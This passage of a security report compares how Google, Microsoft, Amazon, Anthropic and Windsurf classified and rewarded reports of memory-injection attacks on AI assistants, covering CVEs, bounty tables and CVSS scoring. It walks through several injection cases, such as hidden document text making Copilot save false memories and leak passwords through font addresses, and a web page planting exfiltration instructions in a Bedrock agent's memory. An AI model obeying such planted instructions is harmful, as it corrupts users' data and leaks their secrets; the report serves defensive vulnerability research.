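| What the user could see | The planted condition, then a notice | Not described | A one-word reply |
| Effect on memory | False facts added | "Polluted" | Every note deleted |
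| Reward | None | $1,337 | $15,000 |

The Jira attack required only one ordinary request from the victim. Rehberger's attack required an extra step, which Google had given as a reason for rating its probability low, so this difference probably affected Google's assessment of the Jira attack.

Behi's report is also stronger because the attack is less visible than Rehberger's, though the difference is smaller than the article's word "silently" suggests. A user who asks for a list of tasks and gets one word back will notice that something went wrong. But the reply doesn't mention memory, and the notes are already gone. Rehberger's victim could delete the false notes at once, whereas Behi's has to work out what the empty memory used to contain.

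The email attack required less access than the Jira attack but earned less than a tenth as much. Anyone can send a document or an email, but only a colleague, a contractor or someone else with access to the Jira project could assign the task. Google's abuse rules treat an attack that needs prior access as less probable, so if access had decided the rewards, the email attack would have earned more.

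The choice of demonstration may have mattered a good deal. Rehberger's false notes looked like a prank, whereas Behi deleted everything in memory, an obvious loss. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover its cloud products, state that the company judges impact by what researchers have shown rather than what might be possible, though they also say the panel will consider a flaw's maximum impact even if the reporter missed it. Those rules didn't govern Rehberger's report, but triagers anywhere are likely to find the deletion of a user's memories more persuasive than the addition of silly ones.

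The product may have mattered too. Companies pay for Gemini Enterprise and connect it to their internal systems, so Google has commercial reasons to take an attack on it seriously. Losing a business assistant's notes may also do more harm.

The rules that applied probably explain more of the gap than any of this, since the standard abuse grid stopped below $15,000. The panel could pay more for an unusually clever or severe flaw, but it seems unlikely to have done so for a short instruction in a Jira task.

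### Which rules produced $15,000?

Context manipulation is the obvious category for the Jira report, but the reward was too large for it. The reported cap for that category is $5,000. Google can raise its top reward by 50%, and even the same increase here would bring the total to only $7,500.

The reward matches the $15,000 maximum for a rogue action in a standard product. SecurityWeek's examples of standard products don't include Gemini Enterprise, so this explanation depends on how Google ranked it. Google could also have treated it as a flagship product and paid less than the $20,000 maximum. Data leaks also have a $15,000 maximum, but no data left the account in Behi's demonstration.

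Google's cloud bounty is another candidate. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* places the Gemini Enterprise line within Google Cloud. The bounty covers flaws that substantially affect the integrity of user data. For security flaws that require some interaction between attacker and victim, it pays $5,000 to $15,000 in the two highest product tiers. Behi would not have needed to submit a report there, since Google passes each report to whichever panel would pay the most.

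Under either explanation, Google treated the deletion of a user's memories as a security matter even though nothing leaked. That would be a considerable change from the low rating it gave Rehberger's report. The evidence is weak, since it consists of one researcher's account and some arithmetic.

It is harder to tell whether the email reward came from the old abuse grid or the new programme. The old grid included rewards of $1,337, but Google also uses that number, which spells "leet" (hacker slang for "elite") in digits, in its cloud table. The payment is also below the new programme's $5,000 cap for context manipulation, so it could have been made under that programme.

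A reward of $15,000 is large for a Google AI bounty. According to Google's review of the year, researchers at an event in Tokyo in April 2025 filed more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. The AI programme itself had paid out $350,000 by the time TechRadar published *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026).

Behi doesn't say whether Google fixed either flaw. UMass Amherst reports that Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform now uses a design by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai that checks each action an agent proposes against the user's request before the action runs. Summarising a task list doesn't involve deleting every saved memory, so this kind of check should stop the Jira attack if Google applies it to the memory tool.

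## Microsoft in 2025 and 2026: Copilot memory reports handled as security cases

Microsoft handled memory injection as a security matter from the first known reports it received, in October 2025. That December, it reported that it had fixed the unwanted memory writes, about three months before it closed the data leak that Johann Rehberger had reported alongside them. In 2024, OpenAI had instead closed the data leak and left the memory writes unfixed. Microsoft issued CVEs in connection with two sets of reports, but it titled both "Information Disclosure" and did not mention memory in either.

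### Rehberger's five tickets

Rehberger tested two of the dozens of Microsoft products named Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the workplace assistant built into Word, Excel and other Office applications, and it can read an employee's email, chats and shared documents. Consumer Copilot is the assistant people use on Microsoft's website and in its Edge browser. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes five tickets that Rehberger sent over a few weeks to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives vulnerability reports.

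Microsoft 365 Copilot gained a memory feature in 2025, and it was on by default. Rehberger found that text in a document could make Copilot save false memories, including one that the user preferred replies in Mandarin. Copilot then answered English questions in Chinese. Text in a document could also make it delete memories, which an attacker might do to remove the evidence. The only sign of a change was "Memory updated" in small type below the user's own message.

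Consumer Copilot had different memory tools and the same weakness, since an uploaded file could write to its store of facts about the user.

The most serious attack combined a planted memory with a leak:

1. An uploaded document plants the attacker's instruction in memory through delayed tool invocation, as in Rehberger's Gemini attack. This time the user's yes or no answers a question about whether the summary was helpful.
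2. In a later conversation, the user pastes in a password. Copilot writes a small web page that loads a font, and puts the password in the font's address.
3. Copilot opens a preview of the page, the browser requests the font, and the password reaches the attacker's server.

Rehberger used a font because Microsoft had already restricted images. The preview removed ordinary image tags, and a Content-Security-Policy limited where other images could come from. The policy for fonts was looser and varied between the sites that host Copilot, so a leak that one site blocked might work on another.

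The font leak also worked without memory. In one demonstration, the user opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there", and Copilot found an email and sent its contents to Rehberger's server.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | Rehberger reports the leak |
| 12 November | Microsoft confirms that it can reproduce it |
| 19 November | Rehberger sends the version with a planted memory |
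| 6 December | Microsoft reports the planted-memory attack fixed |
| 17 December | Microsoft awards a bounty for the leak report |
| 25 February 2026 | Microsoft is rolling out a fix for the leak |
| 5 March | Microsoft marks the leak as fixed |

Microsoft also reported that the simpler writes and deletions were fixed in December. Fixing the leak took 140 days, longer than the roughly three months OpenAI usually needed. Microsoft may have found it quicker to filter incoming documents than to change a preview feature that appeared in many applications.

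Rehberger suspects that the December fix was more model training and more blocking of hostile content. When he retried an attack on consumer Copilot in 2026, Copilot consistently blocked his document, which fits that explanation. Such a filter works only on new documents, so a memory planted in November could presumably have kept leaking passwords until March, unless the user found it or Microsoft removed it.

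Rehberger doesn't give the size of the bounty. His detailed timeline covers only the main leak ticket, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would have paid for the memory writes on their own.

### What CVE-2026-24299 covers

Rehberger put CVE-2026-24299 in the title of his account, but its public record, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is narrower than his talk. Microsoft wrote the entry as the issuer and published it on 19 March. It describes a flaw that lets an attacker "disclose information over a network" and doesn't mention memory.

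The severity score supports the narrow reading. CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 scale for rating vulnerabilities, has separate settings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft set confidentiality to high and the other two to none, for a score of 5.3. The score would have been 6.8 if Microsoft had also set integrity to high to reflect the memory writes.

Microsoft reserved the number on 21 January 2026, more than six weeks after it reported that it had fixed the planted-memory attack. Only the data leak was still unfixed, so the entry almost certainly covers the leak and not the memory write.

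Microsoft issues CVEs for Copilot flaws that only alter data. In June 2026 it published CVE-2026-42895, a "Tampering" flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, rated as having a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The entry doesn't connect the flaw to memory, but it shows that Microsoft had a label suitable for memory injection.

An administrator who read only CVE-2026-24299 would learn that Copilot could have leaked data, but would have no reason to check employees' saved memories for false notes. Microsoft still disclosed more than OpenAI generally would under OpenAI's CVE policy.

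### Microsoft's severity criteria for AI flaws

Microsoft's approach owes something to rules it wrote before Copilot had this memory. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) extended its "bug bar", the guide it uses to rate vulnerabilities, to flaws specific to AI. The current criteria put prompt injection under "inference manipulation", meaning an attack that changes a model's response without changing the model. Microsoft rates it by what the attacker can do:

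- Stealing another user's data, or performing privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything.
- The same result is Important if the attack needs some interaction, such as a click.
- Merely influencing or manipulating the model's output has a separate row below these two.

Under these criteria, a prompt injection can be a security vulnerability even though the model caused it by following the wrong text. OpenAI's 2024 label depended on the model's behaviour, whereas Microsoft's triagers start from the effect on another user. Microsoft has a separate class for "content-related issues", such as hate speech or election falsehoods. It decides whether these are in scope but does not rate their severity.

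The criteria don't mention memory, so a triager has to choose which row applies. Saving a note could count as a privileged action because it uses the user's authority to change data in their account. A triager who looked only at the consequences of a false note saying the user is vegetarian might decide that it merely influences later answers. Deleting every note is harder to describe that way, because the data is gone before Copilot produces another answer.

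Microsoft describes the criteria as guidelines and seems to apply them flexibly. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists Microsoft's rating for CVE-2026-24299 as Critical, although the CVSS score is only medium and the CVSS metrics list user interaction as required. Rehberger considered the leak "zero-click" because the victim only had to use Copilot normally, and Microsoft may have agreed.

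The choice of category also affects the reward. These are the highest standard awards in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers consumer Copilot:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

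If a report fits several types, Microsoft pays the highest award, which could help someone who reports a planted memory that leaks data. CVE-2026-24299, for example, has "Information Disclosure" in its title and command injection as its technical weakness. A researcher who can show only that a false note was planted would probably have to rely on the bottom row, and would earn nothing if Microsoft rated the report low.

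Some exclusions could also apply to memory reports. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for denial-of-service attacks, and Rehberger uses that term for deleting a user's legitimate preferences. A researcher reporting the same finding would do better to call it unauthorised deletion of data. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for a class of flaw when it is already investigating broad mitigations, so later memory reports could be ineligible once it has started work on memory in general.

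The consumer programme doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for that product from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. Rehberger received his award two months before that bounty began, so Microsoft must have paid him under other rules.

### What Microsoft says it changed

In June 2026, Microsoft published an account of memory security that it described as a case study based on MSRC cases. Microsoft credited Rehberger as the first finder, along with Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. Compared with the CVE, this account is better evidence that Microsoft regarded unwanted memory writes as security cases in their own right.

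Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that a web page could make Copilot's summarising feature save a memory the user didn't want. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the memory persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft deployed a fix to every organisation that required no action from them. The article dates the finding to 2026, so the December 2025 fixes had apparently not blocked every way to inject memories.

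Microsoft describes two checks on new memories. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them before Copilot writes anything, and a test called Task Adherence compares the action Copilot is about to take with the user's request.

In a case like the dinner document, the second check, Task Adherence, could stop the memory write without recognising the hidden passage as hostile. An attacker can reword the passage until a classifier misses it, but the user still asked for a summary, and a summary doesn't require a new note about the user's diet.

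It should also help against delayed tool invocation, because someone who answers "yes" when Copilot asks whether a summary was helpful has not asked it to remember anything. But an attacker could mislead the check too if it infers what the user wants partly from text that the attacker got Copilot to repeat. Microsoft gives no error rates for either check.

Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot "is designed to run" Task Adherence on every explicit memory write, but doesn't say whether the test also applies to details Copilot infers about users from their chat history. That history can include a stranger's document if the user has asked Copilot about it.

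Måløy's later work gives some reason to doubt that filters are effective. He built a Word document whose hidden text made Copilot halve the financial figures in a report and copy the hidden text into the new file. Microsoft changed the product in early April 2026, but he got around the fix by rewording his text. Microsoft upgraded the model on 14 July, and by the next day his attack worked again.

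That attack didn't involve memory, which is probably easier to protect. Copilot has to take material from other documents when it drafts a report, so a check can't simply treat copied text as suspicious. Saving a note is a separate action, so a check could test whether the user asked for it.

Rehberger recommends that Copilot write a memory automatically only when the user's message clearly calls for it, and otherwise suggest the memory for approval. Similarly, Microsoft's first design principle is that a service should write a memory only when it reflects "legitimate user intent", and should record where the memory came from. Microsoft presents its principles as a direction for future work and doesn't describe an approval step in the current product.

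### Were memory changes logged?

In the June post, Microsoft also promised better records, saying that Microsoft 365 Copilot adds memory updates to an organisation's audit logs. Security staff could search for the MemoryUpdated field in Defender and Sentinel, two Microsoft security products, and build alerts on it.

Two months earlier, Microsoft had told customers something different in its documentation, which Rehberger quoted as of 13 April 2026: "Memory and personalization actions don't generate audit log entries in Purview." Purview is Microsoft's system for compliance and records. Rehberger argued that a feature that lets untrusted content change an assistant shouldn't be on by default without logs.

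The simplest explanation is that Microsoft added logging between April and June. Alternatively, the records may appear in Defender and Sentinel but not in Purview, in which case both statements could be true. Microsoft doesn't give a start date for the new field, so an organisation investigating an attack from late 2025 may not find a record of it.

The June post also seems to conflict with the documentation on retention. Microsoft wrote in the post that memory is governed by the same "retention rules" as email, chat and documents, but in the documentation it tells administrators that the retention policies they set in Purview don't apply to Copilot memory. The documentation seems to have been right at the time, because in August Microsoft (2026) still listed retention for Copilot memory as in development on its product roadmap.

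The planned feature would keep earlier versions of a memory for investigators. This would help most after a memory is edited or deleted, because an alert about the change doesn't by itself show what the memory used to contain. Microsoft described a goal of full tracing, from the source document to the saved note to later answers.

Administrators can use Microsoft's tools to search employees' saved and inferred memories and delete them. They can also turn memory off, which stops Copilot from using saved memories but doesn't delete them. Deleting the chat that produced a saved memory doesn't delete the memory either.

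### CoSnitch and its separate route to memory

In August 2026 the security company Varonis published three flaws in consumer Copilot under one name. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes them as follows:

- A link could open Copilot with a prompt already filled in and run it as soon as the page loaded.
- A prompt run this way could collect data from connected services such as Gmail and send it out when Copilot fetched a web address.
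- A web page with hidden instructions could write to Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary.

The first two formed the data leak. The links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons also carried prepared prompts. Microsoft had traced those links in February to companies in 14 industries. Varonis found an undocumented setting that meant the user didn't have to press Enter.

Varonis showed that in the summary attack, a victim could ask Copilot for an ordinary summary and receive a plausible one, but end up with an altered Copilot memory. The attack needed neither the special link nor a connected service. In one example, the planted memory was an instruction to treat a known software vulnerability as harmless. A user who relied on Copilot's answer about that vulnerability might leave a computer unpatched, even though nobody had taken any data from the account.

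(An attacker with the automatic link could write to memory as well, because Copilot treated the prompt as the user's own.)

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. Rehberger had learned on 6 December 2025 that Microsoft had fixed memory writes through uploaded files in the same product. Varonis doesn't say when it ran its tests, so it's unclear whether it found the web-page route before that fix or the fix didn't cover that route.

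The day it released the patches, Microsoft published CVE-2026-24301, which credits Lior Adar of Varonis and two other finders. The entry lists the impact as "Information Disclosure", rates the flaw Critical and gives it a CVSS score of 8.8. It doesn't describe the attack steps or mention memory.

Microsoft's impact settings are broader than those for Rehberger's leak. It set integrity to high this time, which would fit a memory write. It also set availability to high, although Varonis did not demonstrate anything that stopped Copilot from working. Microsoft may have reasoned that a prompt running with the user's access could do almost anything. If only confidentiality had been set to high, the score would have been 6.5.

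The CVE therefore covers the leak, but it is unclear whether it also covers the web page that writes to memory. Varonis listed three vulnerabilities and then referred to "patches" in the plural, so Microsoft probably fixed the memory route too. Neither company has published a separate description of that fix.

Microsoft states in the entry that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability and that users don't need to do anything. That may be true of the leak, but Varonis found that planted memories had no expiry date and survived a password change, so anyone already affected would have to delete them in the memory settings. Varonis had seen no sign of real attacks, but this is only mildly reassuring because it also found that a memory write left no log entry that security software would flag. Microsoft's June post describes audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot but doesn't mention any for the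 consumer version.

### A Copilot injection that Microsoft declined

Microsoft doesn't accept every prompt injection as a vulnerability, even when a researcher demonstrates a leak. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, advisory TRA-2025-53, concerns a programming assistant and doesn't involve memory. Tenable showed that the assistant could follow instructions in the name of a file in the user's project, then run a program from the same project that sent a file's contents to an outside server.

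Tenable submitted the finding to MSRC in August 2025. On 3 October, less than two weeks before Rehberger reported the font leak, Microsoft replied that the finding was not a security vulnerability. It considered the behaviour consistent with Workspace Trust, the code editor feature that lets users decide whether to trust a project. In its view, a user who adds a malicious file to a trusted project has accepted the risk.

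The attack was also less reliable than Rehberger's. It failed on some attempts, and some of the assistant's actions needed the user's approval. Tenable answered that people may approve such requests quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup program is normal in a new project. It rated the flaw as medium severity and reproduced it again on 20 October. Two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the information with its engineers, but according to Tenable's advisory, there will be no fix.

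Microsoft considered the user's decision to trust the project a sufficient safeguard. This reason had little to do with whether the model or the software was at fault. The people in Rehberger's demonstrations had also opened a file from someone else, but he doesn't describe Microsoft asking them whether Copilot should trust it. If Microsoft added such a question, it could use the same argument to reject a report about a planted memory.

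## Amazon, Anthropic and Windsurf: three other responses

Researchers have also planted memories in Amazon's service for building AI agents, in Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, and in the AI code editor Windsurf. Amazon pointed to a customer's choice to leave a filter off, and Anthropic pointed to a user's choice to trust a folder of code. Windsurf gave no classification. Anthropic also closed a report about Claude, its chat assistant, as a safety issue, much as OpenAI had done in 2024.

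| Product | What researchers showed | Label | Repair | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | A web page plants an instruction that leaks later bookings | "Not a vulnerability" in the platform | None reported | The business that built the agent |
| Claude Code | An installed package rewrites the memory files | None published | Memory loses its place in the system prompt | Anthropic, then the user |
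| Claude chat assistant | An image adds false notes | Safety issue | None reported | Nobody |
| Windsurf | A source file plants an instruction that leaks later chats | None | Promised without a date | The user |

### Amazon: a filter that the customer switches on

Businesses use Amazon Bedrock Agents to build assistants for their customers. If a business turns on memory, a model summarises each session when it ends, and the service adds the summary to the system instructions for that user's later sessions. The business can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

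Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on the service and attacked it. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published on 9 October 2025, describes the result:

1. The user asks the assistant to read a web page about national parks, which contains hidden instructions.
2. The assistant answers normally, because the instructions are aimed at the model that will summarise the session.
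3. The session ends, and the attacker's instructions go into the summary.
4. Several days later the user books a flight. The assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server, through its tool for reading web pages.

The user saw nothing unusual in either session. ChatGPT had at least displayed "Memory updated" in 2024.

Unit 42 wrote that this was not a vulnerability in Amazon's platform and attributed it to the unsolved problem of prompt injection. Amazon, which reviewed the work before publication, considered the risk easy to reduce and recommended Bedrock Guardrails, a filter with a setting for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off to represent a minimally protected agent. Developers can also enable a pre-processing step, in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe.

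Unit 42 repeats Amazon's view that these protections would stop the attack, but reports no test with either one enabled. The pre-processing step seems unlikely to stop it, because it checks what the user submits, and this user submitted an ordinary request containing a web address. Guardrails seems more promising, provided the developer applies it to the text retrieved from the page.

Amazon can reasonably hold the customer responsible for the leak, because Unit 42 had given its assistant a tool that could open an attacker's address, and a developer can restrict such a tool to approved sites. The memory write is harder to blame on the customer, because Unit 42 used Amazon's default templates unchanged, both for writing the summary and for inserting it into later sessions. Those templates, which Amazon could change for every customer at once, passed a stranger's web page to the summarising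 model and then placed the summary among trusted instructions.

Unlike ChatGPT, this arrangement also involves a third party, the travel company. The traveller can't turn on Guardrails and probably can't tell whether the company did.

Amazon took a similar position in 2026 on AgentCore, another of its agent platforms. Unit 42 found that the starter toolkit created access permissions that were far too broad. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* explains that they let any agent in an account read and poison every other agent's memory. Because the flaw was in access control, this didn't require hidden instructions. Amazon replied that the automatically created permissions "should never be used in a production system", so customers again had to replace its defaults with something safer.

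### Claude Code: a package that rewrites memory

Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer, where it can read and edit files and run commands. It keeps its memories in ordinary text files in the user's home directory. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files directly into the system prompt.

Cisco's attack starts when a user asks Claude Code to set up a project downloaded from the internet. Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. Packages can run a script during installation, which is a normal feature and a well-known risk. Cisco's script overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed the user's settings to turn memory back on if the user had disabled it.

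Cisco then asked where to store a secret key for an online service. Claude Code recommended putting it in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it, and gave no warning.

An ordinary program wrote the false memories and the model read them later, so this isn't memory injection in the usual sense, where the model writes them. OpenAI's label "model safety issue" would fit poorly, because training the model to resist hostile text would not have prevented the write.

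Cisco reports Anthropic's reasoning but no formal label. Anthropic treats the user of the computer as fully trusted and deliberately lets scripts running as that user change settings and memories. It also holds users responsible for checking the packages they install.

Anthropic changed Claude Code anyway. Since version 2.1.50, released on 20 February 2026, it no longer puts user memories in the system prompt, so the model gives them less authority. The change isn't listed in the release notes for that version.

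People at Cisco have described the outcome in stronger terms than Anthropic's position supports. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, which a member of the Cisco team wrote for the security non-profit OWASP, calls the finding a vulnerability named MemoryTrap. Cisco's Idan Habler called it "remediated" in an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*.

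"Reduced" would be more accurate, because a false note can still reach the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code still loads its own notes at the start of every session, though it treats them as "context, not enforced configuration". Cisco doesn't report how often Claude Code followed planted notes after the change. Cisco's script also installed a command that ran before every prompt and could add text to the model's context, and Cisco doesn't mention a fix for this.

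### Before and after the trust prompt

When users first open a folder in Claude Code, a dialog has them choose whether to trust it. If they do, the project's own settings take effect, including any commands set to run automatically. Anthropic treats this decision as the security boundary, so how it classifies a report depends largely on whether the harm occurs before or after the user trusts the folder.

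Flaws that bypass the dialog count as vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one that let a malicious project pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted and run its commands immediately. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84. An earlier flaw that let certain commands run before the user had accepted a folder appears in the release notes as "a security issue".

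Vendors respond differently to reports of attacks that start after the user has accepted a dialog. Adversa AI, a security company, says Anthropic declined its report because accepting the dialog meant consenting to the project's full configuration. Adversa found that Google's, Cursor's and GitHub's command-line assistants behave the same way as Anthropic's.

Anthropic explained its position most fully in a case from August 2026. In that case, a programmer trusts a project and, months later, opens a stranger's proposed change in the same folder. Starting Claude Code then runs the stranger's commands. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that this was "working as designed". In Anthropic's view, trust in a folder extends to whatever the user later downloads into it, including other people's branches. Anthropic cited the rule in Microsoft's VS Code editor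 as its model, and Microsoft had used workspace trust to refuse Tenable's Copilot report in 2025.

Immersive Labs concedes that the reply is consistent with Anthropic's rules but objects to the rules themselves. Someone who trusts a project hasn't agreed to trust every change anyone proposes to it. Immersive suggests that Claude Code record what the configuration files looked like when the user trusted the project, and ask again if they change.

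Cisco's attack came after the user had made two such decisions, by trusting the folder and approving the installation. Anthropic's argument is strong here because a script running as the user can steal passwords or delete files directly. Protecting only the memory files from it would achieve little.

The argument is weaker on how much the user consented to. The user agreed to set up one project, but the script changed the advice that Claude Code gave in every project. Removing the package wouldn't remove the planted memories.

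Users may also make fewer of these decisions themselves than Anthropic's position implies. Anthropic advises users on its security page to review suggested commands before approving them. But according to the same page, a separate model reviews actions in the user's place by default and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Users can choose a manual mode, which requires their approval before most commands run.

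None of this reasoning applies easily to a chat assistant. The dinner document can't run a program on anyone's computer, and it has only the authority the assistant gives it. The user also hasn't answered any question about whether to trust it.

### Claude's chat memory: closed as a safety issue

Rehberger tested that case too. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes how he used ChatGPT to make an image containing a puzzle, then asked Claude Opus 4.7, a new model at the time, to analyze it. Claude saved four false notes, including claims that the user was called Neo and was a NASA astronaut.

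The attack worked in five of ten attempts, exactly the rate that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires. In all ten, the model either identified a possible prompt injection or questioned whether it should store the notes, but in five it stored them anyway.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic in March 2026, presumably with a version made for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic closed the ticket as a safety issue and encouraged him to send the research to its address for model bugs. He did, but never heard back. Nobody has published Anthropic's reasons for closing the ticket.

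Anthropic had some defences. Claude's instructions for the memory tool prohibit storing verbatim commands, such as an order to fetch a web address on every message. SpAIware worked in much the same way, and Embrace The Red raises the possibility that Anthropic added the line in response. The rule would not stop an attacker from storing a false job or allergy. The instructions also require Claude to check with the user before removing or replacing a note, but not before adding one.

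Anthropic has treated leaks differently, though not at first. On 25 October 2025, Rehberger reported that a malicious document could make Claude upload a user's past conversation to an attacker's Anthropic account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* records that Anthropic closed the ticket an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a problem in its process.

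In July 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) described an attack, found by Ayush Paul, that leaked Claude's memories. Claude could open links on a page it had already fetched, so a hostile site could lead it through a series of links that spelled out private details. Paul obtained the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping Claude from following links on pages it had fetched.

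### Windsurf: a report without a decision

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent called Cascade. In 2025 Rehberger found that Cascade could save memories without asking the user. He put instructions in a comment in a source file, and when a programmer asked Cascade to analyse the file, Cascade stored them. The planted memory then made Cascade leak the programmer's later conversations through an invisible image, as in Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's Mac app.

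According to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, Rehberger reported the attack on 30 May 2025, and Windsurf acknowledged it a few days later. Windsurf did not answer his further enquiries, so he published after about three months, leaving out some technical details. He probably published on 22 August, since the post before it, Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, was episode 21 of a series that ran daily that month, as Willison records in *The Summer of Johann*.

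Around the time Rehberger published his post, Windsurf told him it would work on fixes but gave no date. He promised to publish the missing details once the fixes were out, and his post has no such update. Adversa AI's rating of the product, *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, lists the planted-memory risk, but the rating is undated, so it is weak evidence about whether Windsurf fixed the problem.

Windsurf never told Rehberger whether it considered the report a safety issue or a vulnerability. The company was in turmoil that summer after losing its chief executive and core staff, so its silence may be weak evidence of how it viewed memory.

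Two other security companies reported leaks in Windsurf, and only one got a reply. Tenable (2025) reported its leak on 15 July. Windsurf asked it to use a bounty platform, and when Tenable said it couldn't, Windsurf agreed the same day to continue by email. OpenAI had been much less flexible about the reporting channel in December 2024. By 18 August Windsurf had put the bug in its queue, though the advisory lists no fix. HiddenLayer (2025) reported a leak on 1 August, received no reply, and published on 17 October.

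A similar leak in Cursor, a competing editor, did receive a public identifier, CVE-2025-54132. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how a source file could make Cursor's agent look up stored memories and send them out through a link in a diagram. Like Windsurf, Cursor is software that people install, so the usual reason for issuing a CVE applies. This CVE covers reading memories but not writing them.

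Rehberger again recommended an approval step for new memories. He noted that two other coding agents, Devin and Manus, already had one, so it was practical in a real product.

Until Windsurf made such a change, its users had to protect themselves by reviewing their stored memories. According to Embrace The Red, the only sign of a new memory was a small notice in the corner of the window, and finding the list of memories took several clicks. Even Rehberger, who was looking for this kind of problem, several times failed to notice at first that Windsurf had added a memory during ordinary use.

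## Is an unwanted memory write a security vulnerability? The arguments

An unwanted memory write meets the usual definition of a security vulnerability, because an outsider exploits a weakness in a product and harms the integrity of a user's data. Reports of these writes are hard for vendors to handle, since a model can respond differently each time and nobody knows how to make one ignore every hidden instruction. The problem is still a security vulnerability, although these difficulties affect how severe it is and how a vendor should repair it.

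### Who may change the notes?

In the dinner example, the user is allowed to add or delete notes, and so is the assistant on the user's behalf. The stranger who hid the passage has no access to the account but gets the assistant to make the change. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone misleads a component into using privileges that person lacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

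The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability also covers conditions that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Most users would assume that strangers aren't allowed to edit their assistant's memory, so there is at least an implicit policy. In Gemini the policy was nearly explicit, since Rehberger got around an existing Google restriction that seemed meant to prevent such writes.

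The change also lasts until someone deletes the note. At least some of the attacks were reproducible, since Rehberger's later web pages wrote to ChatGPT's memory nearly every time.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a flaw's cause or its effect should decide the label. Piao and colleagues describe both views. Some people consider AI flaws different because attackers exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, which traditional threat models don't cover. Others hold that a command that leaks data is a vulnerability whether it passes through a database or a language model. OpenAI's 2024 label reflected the cause, while Microsoft's triage criteria start from the effect.

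The effect of a memory injection is a better basis for triage than its cause. A triager can see a false note in the user's memory, but may not be able to tell how much the model contributed to it and how much the surrounding software did.

### How CVSS scores a leak and a false note

CVSS, the standard severity scale, which Microsoft used for its Copilot CVEs, doesn't rank leaks above altered data. But analysts can't use it to decide whether an unwanted memory write is a vulnerability, because they apply it to flaws they have already accepted as vulnerabilities.

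The non-profit FIRST maintains CVSS. In version 3.1, the basic score for a flaw that affects only the product containing it is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none, so swapping the values of C and I doesn't change the score.

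The remaining letters describe the attack. If it works over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77) or privileges (0.85), and requires a user action, such as asking for a summary (0.62), exploitability is 2.835. High impact on integrity alone adds 3.595, for a total of 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

| Illustrative case | Confidentiality | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker reads a private conversation | High | None | 6.5 |
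| An attacker rewrites the whole memory | None | High | 6.5 |
| An attacker adds a false note about diet | None | Low | 4.3 |
| A planted memory leaks later conversations | High | High | 8.1 |

The ratings in the table are examples, not any vendor's assessment. A vendor that prefers reports of leaks can't cite the formula as its reason, but it can still favor them by rating the integrity loss as low.

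That choice involves a good deal of judgement. FIRST reserves the high integrity rating for a total loss of integrity, or for a smaller change with a direct and serious consequence for the affected component. The rating is low if the attacker can change only a limited amount of data or can't control the consequence. Adding one note that the user is vegetarian fits the low rating. Rewriting every note looks like a total loss if the component is the memory store, but less so if it is the whole assistant.

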